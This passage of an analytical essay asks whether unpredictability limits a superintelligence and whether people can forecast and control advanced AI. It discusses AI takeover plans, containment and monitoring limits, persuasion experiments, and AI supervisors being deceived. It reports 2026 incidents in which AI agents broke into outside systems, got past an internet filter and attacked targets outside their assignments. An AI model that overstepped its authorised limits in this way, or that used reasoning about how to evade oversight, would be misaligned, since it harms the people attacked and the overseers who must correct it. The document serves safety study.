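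Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding errors cause many of the failures in systems where several models work together. That is possible, since a changed token in one model's message becomes part of another's input, but their experiments tested only single models. Outside such studies, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated during an evaluation without anyone having planned it.

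## Whether unpredictability limits what a superintelligence could do

The language models in those experiments are far weaker than a superintelligence, but some limits on prediction apply to every forecaster. Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that it could not become arbitrarily good at everything. Their argument has four premises:

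1. Some systems are chaotic.
2. No intelligence can remove all uncertainty, because quantum effects and thermal motion disturb everything at the scale of atoms.
3. In some chaotic systems, this atomic uncertainty soon grows large enough to change events that people care about.
4. Many skills depend on predicting what will follow from each possible choice.

AI Impacts concludes that some skills have low ceilings that even a superintelligence could not exceed, and compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could hardly do better. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, and computers have been better than the best human player since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, however intelligent they are.

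The argument works best against stories in which a superintelligence plans a long sequence of events in advance. In one such story, an AI shut in a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because the chain would pass through something chaotic at some point. It also admits that it found no written version of the story and that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

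The first two premises are solid. The third is well supported for fluids but uncertain for brains, as Heninger and Johnson accept. It also doesn't cover everything that people find hard to predict. Rock in the Earth's mantle may move chaotically, but AI Impacts puts its Lyapunov time at tens of millions of years, so chaos hardly matters there on a human timescale. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure conditions inside a fault, and a superintelligence with better instruments might predict them more accurately.

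The fourth premise is the weakest. Heninger and Johnson concede that a superintelligence could predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, might find patterns that people have missed, and could perform well above human level in many tasks. AI Impacts adds that people can sometimes engineer the chaos out of a system, or choose which chaotic pattern it follows. Some chaotic systems are therefore not truly unpredictable.

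### Intelligence and long-term goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use unpredictability to assess who would win a conflict between an AI that pursues long-term goals and people who have AI tools for short tasks, such as writing software or designing a bridge. They imagine a company that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and a rival that consists entirely of AI. They doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage.

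One argument that unpredictability would limit a superintelligence is that intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because beyond the predictability horizon even a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. On this view, a strategy that depends on calculating a huge number of moves and countermoves can work in chess, where the rules never change, but is much less useful in business or politics.

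As evidence, they cite average scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests for men in various occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
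| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Politicians and chief executives make the longest plans, yet they score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and lawyers. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores.

These figures only weakly support Barak and Edelman's claim. The heads of the largest companies score almost as high as lawyers, and chief executives' scores rise with company size. Larger companies involve more people and probably longer plans, so by Barak and Edelman's reasoning, running them should depend less on intelligence. All the averages are also within 1.2 standard deviations of the mean, so they can't show what an intelligence far beyond any person's could do.

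AI Impacts agrees that Barak and Edelman have noticed something interesting but rejects their conclusion. Good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world are hard to find, so the best possible performance may still take great skill. But chaos does reduce the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. If leaders need charisma as well as intelligence, and few people have both, companies might choose charismatic leaders with lower test scores. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

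### Too little data to plan an economy

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, also argues that AI will fail at some predictions, but he attributes this to a lack of adequate data rather than to randomness. He writes that no AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation.

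Sunstein applies this to an old dispute about central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could gather the scattered knowledge an economy uses. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have changed this, even if Hayek was right about the benefits of decentralisation. Sunstein thinks Hayek's objection still holds. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, one of his examples is whether two people will fall in love, which could depend on their childhoods and that morning's weather. Another is the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge.

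Sunstein concedes that an AI might predict even the most complex events if it could "know everything about everything". Heninger and Johnson would deny this for chaotic systems, because nobody can know the exact position of every atom. They see the limit as intrinsic, whereas Sunstein sees a practical limit that could shift as sensors and phones collect more data. Sunstein also accepts that AI may forecast more accurately than people in some cases and that its ranges of probabilities may narrow, although he expects some to stay too wide to be useful.

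The examples are better evidence about forecasting than about planning. A planner doesn't need to know who will fall in love to supply enough bread, and can have more baked when the shops start to run out. Markets correct shortages in a similar way, through prices. Failed forecasts of individual lives don't show whether an AI could gather the necessary information as quickly as markets do.

### Avoiding chaos, correcting it or removing it

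An agent can often reach its goal without predicting a chaotic process. It can avoid the process, as professional pinball players do when they keep the ball near the flippers. A general who can't predict next month's weather can still choose a plan that works in rain or sunshine.

If the agent can't avoid the process, it can use feedback, and speed may then matter more than foresight. Suppose the error in some process doubles every hour. It grows by a factor of about 17 million (2²⁴) between daily corrections, but only doubles between hourly ones. A fast AI could therefore control systems that people can't, even if its long-range forecasts were no better than theirs.

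The agent can also change the system so that it becomes predictable. Sunstein gives the toss of a coin as an example of a hard prediction, but the mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues reported in 2007 that they had a machine which controlled the toss so consistently that a coin starting heads up always landed heads up. AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to favour such changes, because plans are easier to make in a less chaotic world. It compares this to planned forests, farms and cities, which tend to be simpler than ones that grow without a plan. This possibility is concerning because a powerful agent could make people more predictable by taking away their choices.

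People often quote the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that what we cannot predict, we shall control. The best source seems to be *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), in which the physicist Freeman Dyson described a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. According to Dyson, von Neumann expected computers to let people predict every stable process in the atmosphere and control every unstable one. Aircraft would release smoke at the few places where a small disturbance could change the weather. Dyson was writing almost forty years after the talk, so the wording may not be exact.

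Dyson told the story as an example of a failed dream, arguing that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. Two years later, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that small nudges can control some chaotic systems, so his claim was too broad. He has been right about the weather so far, since nobody has steered a storm this way outside a simulation.

Control by feedback has weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. If the agent loses access to the system, it can no longer correct errors. People can also deliberately make themselves harder to predict. Even a superintelligence would win only a third of the rounds on average against someone who plays rock, paper, scissors by rolling a die. Inspectors who choose their dates at random prevent anyone from planning around them, as long as the random numbers stay secret.

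### What a long forecast is worth

The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, examined how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can keep adjusting. Their model has a decision-maker who chooses a number X in each period, such as how much a factory produces. The ideal value θ changes over time, and her loss in each period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X_old)²

The first term is the penalty for missing the ideal value. The second is the penalty for changing course, which increases with α. Because this second penalty depends on the square of the change, one large change is penalized more than several small ones with the same total. Early warnings therefore help, because they let her adjust gradually.

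In the 2018 working version of the paper, Millner and Heyen show that her best choice is a weighted average of her previous choice and the forecasts for the current and all future periods. By their formula, if α is 1 and each period counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, her previous choice and the forecast for the current period each get a weight of about 39 per cent. The forecast for the next period gets 14 per cent, the one after that 5 per cent, and the forecast for ten periods ahead about 0.002 per cent. Even with α at 3, which they consider fairly large, the forecast for ten periods ahead gets only about 0.05 per cent.

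Long forecasts also lose value because better ones replace them before the event arrives. To measure this, Millner and Heyen had the decision-maker divide a fixed amount of forecast precision among lead times. When they ignored this replacement, long-range forecasts often seemed the most valuable, because the distant future is the most uncertain. When they included it, she put most of the precision into forecasts one to four periods ahead. She put very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when changing course was very expensive.

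The model only partly supports the reply based on feedback. Its decision-maker adapts to a world she can't influence, so she isn't controlling it in the engineering sense. Millner and Heyen caution that their results apply less to actors large enough to change the uncertainties they face, and a superintelligence that tried to take over would be such an actor.

In the model, there are also no mistakes that end the game. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts the model with farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad. An AI that people would shut down after one failed attempt to seize power is more like such a farmer, and might need a reliable forecast for the whole attempt.

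### How far people are below the ceiling

Proving that a skill has a ceiling doesn't show that people are near it. By 2021, according to the American Economic Association, five-day weather forecasts were as accurate as one-day forecasts had been in 1980. The two-week limit on forecasting was the same in both years, but forecasters in 1980 were much further below it. The best forecasts are now useful for about nine days, so a superintelligence could extend them by several days, but not by several weeks.

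Most other skills have no such estimate of their upper limit. Critics of the chaos argument also object that it seems to rule out things people have already done in the same chaotic world, such as eradicating smallpox and travelling to the Moon. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than people, one would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth using. That is unlikely, because science is still making progress.

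Forecasting tournaments offer a partial test. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and language models the same questions about future events. It scores them by the average squared error of their probabilities, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores about 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. If progress continued in a straight line, the models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. In summer 2025 a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, competing against human forecasters.

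These year-old results show that AI systems were approaching the best human forecasters, with no sign that they would level off below them. They don't show how well the newest models forecast. It's also unclear how much anyone could improve on the best people, because nobody knows what score an ideal forecaster would get. If it were 0.07, superforecasters would already be close to the limit, but if it were 0.03, they could still improve a lot. The questions mostly concern events within months, so the scores are little guide to how well anyone can forecast the next decade.

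A superintelligence competing with people would only need to forecast better than they do. By the horizon formula, someone whose initial error is a thousand times smaller can forecast a chaotic system for about seven more Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time is a day, the extra week of warning could decide a battle or a trade, even if neither side could forecast the following month. A low limit on predictability would remove this advantage only if people were already close to that limit.

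### Are unpredictable people hard to manipulate?

Heninger and Johnson suggest that a superintelligence would find it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" of people whose responses it couldn't predict. One way to manipulate someone would be to simulate their brain, try many messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. Chaos in the brain might make this impossible. AI Impacts proposed checking the idea against the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, but had not done so. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about AI manipulation, and pointed out that superior intelligence does little to help persuade a dog to give up a bone.

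*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

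| Persuader | Effect on agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but this didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

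The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive.

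The AI didn't need a model of anyone's brain. The researchers gave it the same general strategy for every volunteer, and it could read each reply before writing the next message. In the main studies, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. Such averages can be enough for a manipulator who doesn't care which people change their minds. If each of a million people independently has a 10 per cent chance of complying with a request, the number who comply will almost certainly be between 99,000 and 101,000. Real totals would be less certain, because people copy each other, as they did when choosing songs in the Music Lab experiment.

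The evidence for long-term control is weaker. When the researchers contacted the volunteers again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI increased donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

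This fits Heninger and Johnson's doubts about lasting control, though people may simply have forgotten a short conversation, which can happen without chaos. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether regular conversations would sustain the effect, and an AI that talked to someone every day could correct its approach as it went. The participants were also strangers who had agreed to take part for pay, so people might resist more when the stakes are high or when someone they trust disagrees.

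### Which plans would still work

The argument from chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. No superintelligence could choose what to say today so that a particular stranger makes a particular mistake ten years from now, or disturb the air so that a storm hits a chosen city next spring.

A plan with many steps can still succeed if the planner can repair it when something goes wrong. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If every step has to work the first time, the plan has a 12 per cent chance of success. If the planner can try each step up to three times, with the same chance at every attempt, the plan's chance of success rises to 98 per cent. This assumes that the planner notices each failure and that nobody stops it from trying again. People who can detect a failed attempt and cut off an AI planner's access would push its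 chances back towards 12 per cent.

Chaos does little to stop an AI from carrying out plans that would work in many possible futures. Money, computing power and copies of itself would be useful to an AI whatever happened next. Engineers design most computers to behave predictably, so chaos does not protect them, and an attack on software can work the same way each time.

If an AI had only one chance at something, the outcome would depend on how long the attempt took and whether the AI could rehearse it. An attempt that took an hour would need a forecast for only that hour. During an attempt that took years and involved millions of people, the AI would have to keep adjusting its plan, which would give people more chances to notice and respond.

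## Whether people can forecast and steer advanced AI

People can interrupt an AI's plan only if they can predict or detect enough of what it does. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can predict every action of a system more intelligent than any person, even if they know its final goals. This limit comes from the forecaster's lower intelligence, so it would hold even if the world were not chaotic.

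### A chess program's moves and its result

Yampolskiy's proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

Chess shows how much people can still predict. Anyone who knew each move of a much stronger program in advance could play as well as the program. As Yampolskiy points out, the developers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make. They only knew that it would try to win. Chess ratings convert a difference of D points between two players into an expected score for the stronger one, with a draw counting as half a win:

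1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A program rated 800 points above its opponent should score 99 per cent of the points, so a spectator who knows only the two ratings can forecast the result with confidence. As the program gets stronger, this forecast becomes safer, but the program's moves become harder to predict.

The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. Someone with a second copy of a deterministic chess program can find its next move by running the copy, without getting better at chess. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance, and he expects sufficiently intelligent agents to share some intermediate goals, whatever their final goals. He concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, but people can make it safer.

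### The prediction problem

The spectator can forecast a win because the program's developers gave it the goal of winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a competition on AI risk, argue that nobody knows an advanced AI's goals in this way. They define the "prediction problem" as working out whether running an AI will lead to outcomes in some acceptable set, such as those in which humanity survives. They consider it more fundamental than the alignment problem of building AI whose values match people's, because checking for a match requires predicting something about what the AI will do.

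Giving an AI good goals does not necessarily avoid the problem of predicting its behaviour. If its goals are only a summary of how it behaves, people have to predict its behaviour before they know its goals. If it learns its goals in training, its developers may misjudge what it has learned. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze might learn to favour red floors, and start painting the floor red once it has paint. Engineers could solve the problem by writing goals directly into an AI, but nobody knows how to do this for systems trained the way today's are.

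This is a good reason not to treat alignment as a substitute for prediction, but it doesn't establish how accurate the predictions need to be. One reader of *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter version of the essay, objected that most people in the field had long ago given up on guarantees of safety. Testing the robot in a maze with a pot of paint would reveal this mistake, but it wouldn't prove that there are no others.

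### What undecidability rules out

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the prediction problem may have no solution, partly because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist.

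In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost everything a program might do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. If any program is followed by an instruction to harm people, the combined program is harmful exactly when the original one stops, so a perfect test for harm would also solve Turing's halting problem. They define containment as stopping a superintelligence when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, they conclude that no procedure can contain it.

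The proof is valid, but it applies to a test that must work for every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's theorem allows a procedure that works on some programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the same reasoning would rule out a general test for calculators, yet engineers still build reliable ones.

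A safety test can also be designed to approve a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe. Such a test would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. Developers can then write their program so that a proof is easy to find. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the developers choose which program to write and don't have to judge any program they are given.

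*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, gives an example that has since become evidence for this reply. A busy beaver is the simple computing machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best known machine with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge used a range of specialised methods to settle all the remaining cases, and proved that the known machine was the five-state busy beaver. But methods like these may fail as programs grow. The best six-state machine known in 2016 ran for more than 10^36534 steps, and nobody has yet identified the six-state busy beaver.

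Alfonseca and colleagues reply that engineers can prove things only about very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence could not be that restricted and still be useful against epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that designers could prevent an AI from running arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody knows how to do this for a highly intelligent system, and they cite work showing that a language model with external memory can in principle run any program.

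An ordinary laptop can also run arbitrary programs, yet engineers still prove things about particular programs on it. The larger obstacles seem to be practical. Engineers did not write the billions of weights in a large neural network one by one, and nobody has defined "harm to people" precisely enough for a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero, which is a much weaker conclusion than their title, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained."

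### Processes without shortcuts

Even when a program's behaviour is decidable, there may be no quick way to predict it. If a number doubles at every step, we can calculate its value after a million steps without working through the steps in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes, even some with very simple rules, have no such shortcut, so predicting a million steps takes about as much work as running them. He called this computational irreducibility.

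Irreducibility limits how fast people can predict a process, but doesn't make prediction impossible. A forecaster with a faster computer or a head start can run the process first, as developers do when they test a copy of an AI before releasing it. They learn only how the AI behaves in conditions like those they tested. This is a serious weakness for language models, because small changes to a prompt can lead to very different text.

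Coarse-graining, or describing a system in less detail, can also help with prediction. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata with no shortcut for predicting individual cells became predictable when they grouped the cells into larger blocks. Similarly, people may be able to predict whether an AI will stay within certain limits without predicting each action.

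### Whether a predictor can be simpler than the AI

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give an argument that doesn't rely on computability. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a safety test simpler than the AI existed, the AI could apply it to itself and learn its own decision in advance. They conclude that no such test can exist.

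This objection applies only to tests that reveal the decision itself. Programmers can prove that a chess program will make only legal moves. The program could check that proof, but doing so would not reveal which move it will choose. A proof that an AI will never send data outside a certain network would likewise not reveal most of its decisions.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the argument doesn't rule out tests that give probabilities, since people can often predict their own choices with some confidence. They doubt such tests because of the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. They take the theorem to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls, so a controller for a dangerous AI would be just as complex and perhaps just as dangerous. That reading is too strong, because a controller can use one response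 for many states of the system. A fuse, for example, protects a complicated computer by reacting only to the current.

### Neural networks and ordinary engineering

Some machine-learning researchers argue that the usual methods of engineering work poorly on today's neural networks. Engineers make an aircraft safe with reliable parts, separate modules and backups. These researchers think a neural network is more like an ecosystem or a market, because its parts adapt to each other during training and its users adapt to it afterwards. When someone tries to control such a system, it can adapt in a way that cancels the effect. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when cases fell. As a result, many policies had surprisingly little effect.

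The same researchers warn against training an AI under weak supervision and improving the supervision gradually. The AI might learn to deceive its supervisors a little better at each stage, much as low doses of an antibiotic allow bacteria to evolve resistance. They recommend strong supervision from the start, a variety of models, and training AI to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

Critics object that the argument is partly circular, because people often call a system complex when they find it hard to understand or control. Another problem is that a single artificial neuron, unlike a shopper or a bacterium, has no aims. The researchers accept this, but reply that groups of neurons might develop aims and that the people around an AI certainly have them. Most of their examples describe a single attempt at control, but a government that sees a policy fail can try another and learn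 from the result. These cases are therefore better evidence against fixed plans than against control that adjusts to feedback.

### Measuring predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replaces the question of whether AI is predictable with a measure of how predictable it is, for a given set of forecasting methods, budget and time horizon. In simplified form, unpredictability is

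Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here v records whether the result at the chosen horizon is good, for example whether an answer is correct or a journey is safe. The forecast p̂ gives the probability of a good result, and S is a penalty for inaccuracy, such as squared error. The minimum is over all forecasting methods available within the budget. A perfectly predictable system has a Q of zero.

Suppose a self-driving car completes 62.5 per cent of its journeys, succeeding on every straight road and failing on every winding one. A forecaster who knows which kind of road the car will take can reach a Q of zero, while one who knows only the average success rate can do no better than 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. If a second car had the same success rate but its failures followed no pattern that anyone could find, knowing the road would not improve on 0.23. Owners could use the predictable car safely by keeping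 it off winding roads. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system will predictably work well.

This definition also explains the chess example. Forecasting the result takes only the two players' ratings and a short formula, while forecasting the moves takes about as much computing as the program uses. An AI that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone isn't enough.

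Rare harms are harder to rule out by testing. If 1,000 randomly chosen uses of an AI cause no harm, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar uses would cause harm. Over a million uses, that still allows up to about 3,000 harmful ones. The calculation also fails if later uses differ from the tested ones, or if the AI recognises a test and behaves differently. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that probabilistic predictions should come with proven margins of error. Testers can provide such margins only for uses like those they have tested.

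### The record of AI forecasts

According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, longer-term trends are visible at larger scales, such as the total computing power AI uses. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average from 2010 to 2024.

Broad measures of AI ability have also improved fairly regularly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Using data up to December 2025, it estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would be about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167.

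Forecasts of particular abilities have been much worse. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI soon reported that its o3 model had solved over 25 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later measured about 10 per cent for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. In September 2026, less than two years after Tao's remark, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier, according to the news outlet QbitAI.

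Panels of forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and AI experts at 8.6 per cent, and an AI did so in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

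Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might overtake people. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace continued, a milestone predicted to take two years would take three.

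Forecasts of when AI will match people's general abilities vary widely. These are median dates from the forecasting website Metaculus in July 2026 and from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May.

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 |
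| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates also assume that such an AI arrives before 2100.

Part of this spread comes from different definitions, and much of the rest from disagreement about which trend to extend. METR estimates the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it put this length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Going from 16 hours to a month of work, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings. METR estimated that the length doubled every 89 days in the period since 2024 and about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Reaching a month of work would take ten months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. Some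 forecasters expect neither rate to last, because computing power may become scarcer or because AI may speed up its own development.

Missing data make these disputes harder to settle. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short, so researchers lose track of the trend beyond that point, when they most need to follow it.

Chaos probably explains little of the spread in forecasts. If it were the main cause, well-informed forecasters would give similar median dates with wide ranges around them, much as weather services can agree on a 30 per cent chance of rain. Instead, their medians differ by decades, which suggests that they use different definitions and models. Chaos may matter more for details, such as which company makes a discovery first. A few people's decisions can also delay a date by months, and forecasts can influence those decisions, so a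 forecast may change the date it predicts.

### Steering by feedback

People don't need to know when advanced AI will arrive if they can make corrections as it develops. Developers already use feedback when they release a model to a few users before everyone else, monitor what it does, pause training when something goes wrong, and let outside evaluators test it. The data-rate theorem implies that making corrections requires enough information, and Ashby's law implies that it requires enough different responses. Each response must also come in time, and people must be able to reverse a step that turns out to be a mistake.

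How quickly people need to respond depends on what they are trying to control. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 19 per cent a month, and monthly tests could keep up. Over two years it would grow 64-fold, so a law that took that long to write and enforce might apply to systems very different from those its drafters had in mind. A single AI agent can do damage within hours, so controlling one may require a much faster response.

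### The pauses of 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows this difference in speed. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. It later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

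Anthropic took longer to find a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic then stopped its external hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

Incidents continued after these pauses. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and within days announced a wider pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools, to last until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of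 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Developers can therefore stop training and start it again, which makes a pause one of the easiest measures to reverse. But the July pause came too late to affect the attack that prompted it, and no pause can undo a break-in or recall a model that anyone can download. The September incident also suggests that the first round of corrections did not remove all the causes. The pauses are much better evidence that developers can stop training than that they can fix problems in it.

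Competition also weakens this kind of control, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Outside evaluators can reduce a company's temptation to overlook bad results, but they can only provide measurements, and someone still has to act on them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with its protections against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the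 same.

### When regulators should act

Kolt and colleagues propose that governments regulate AI as they would other complex systems, such as epidemics and the climate. They say regulators should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, keep revising their rules, and act on weaker evidence of danger when harm could spread from one system to another. They argue that the harm from delay may compound, while the burden of precautions usually only adds up.

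Suppose a fault in a widely used trading program causes losses that start at £1 million and double every day, reaching about £1 billion after ten days. If suspending the program for those ten days costs £50 million, acting on a warning is worthwhile when the warning has at least a 5 per cent chance of being right. But if the losses grew by only £1 million a day, they would reach £11 million, and the suspension would cost more than it saved even if the warning were certain to be right.

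The case for early action therefore depends on whether the harm would spread in this way. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI is connected to other systems, such as power grids or financial markets. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", because a chain of failures may not be foreseeable before it starts.

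Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to abolish. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave government agencies wide discretion over AI, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Act is harder to amend, but it lets officials update some provisions without new legislation.

People can't check everything that millions of AI agents do, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They also warn that systems built on the same model can share the same faults. An automated overseer built on the same model as the agents it monitors might therefore miss the errors that matter most. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the overseer to use a different model.

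Kolt and colleagues leave the exact thresholds for action to future research. For fast-moving incidents, regulators and developers would have to agree beforehand on these thresholds and the response to each. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, which is too little time to start negotiating who may shut down which systems.
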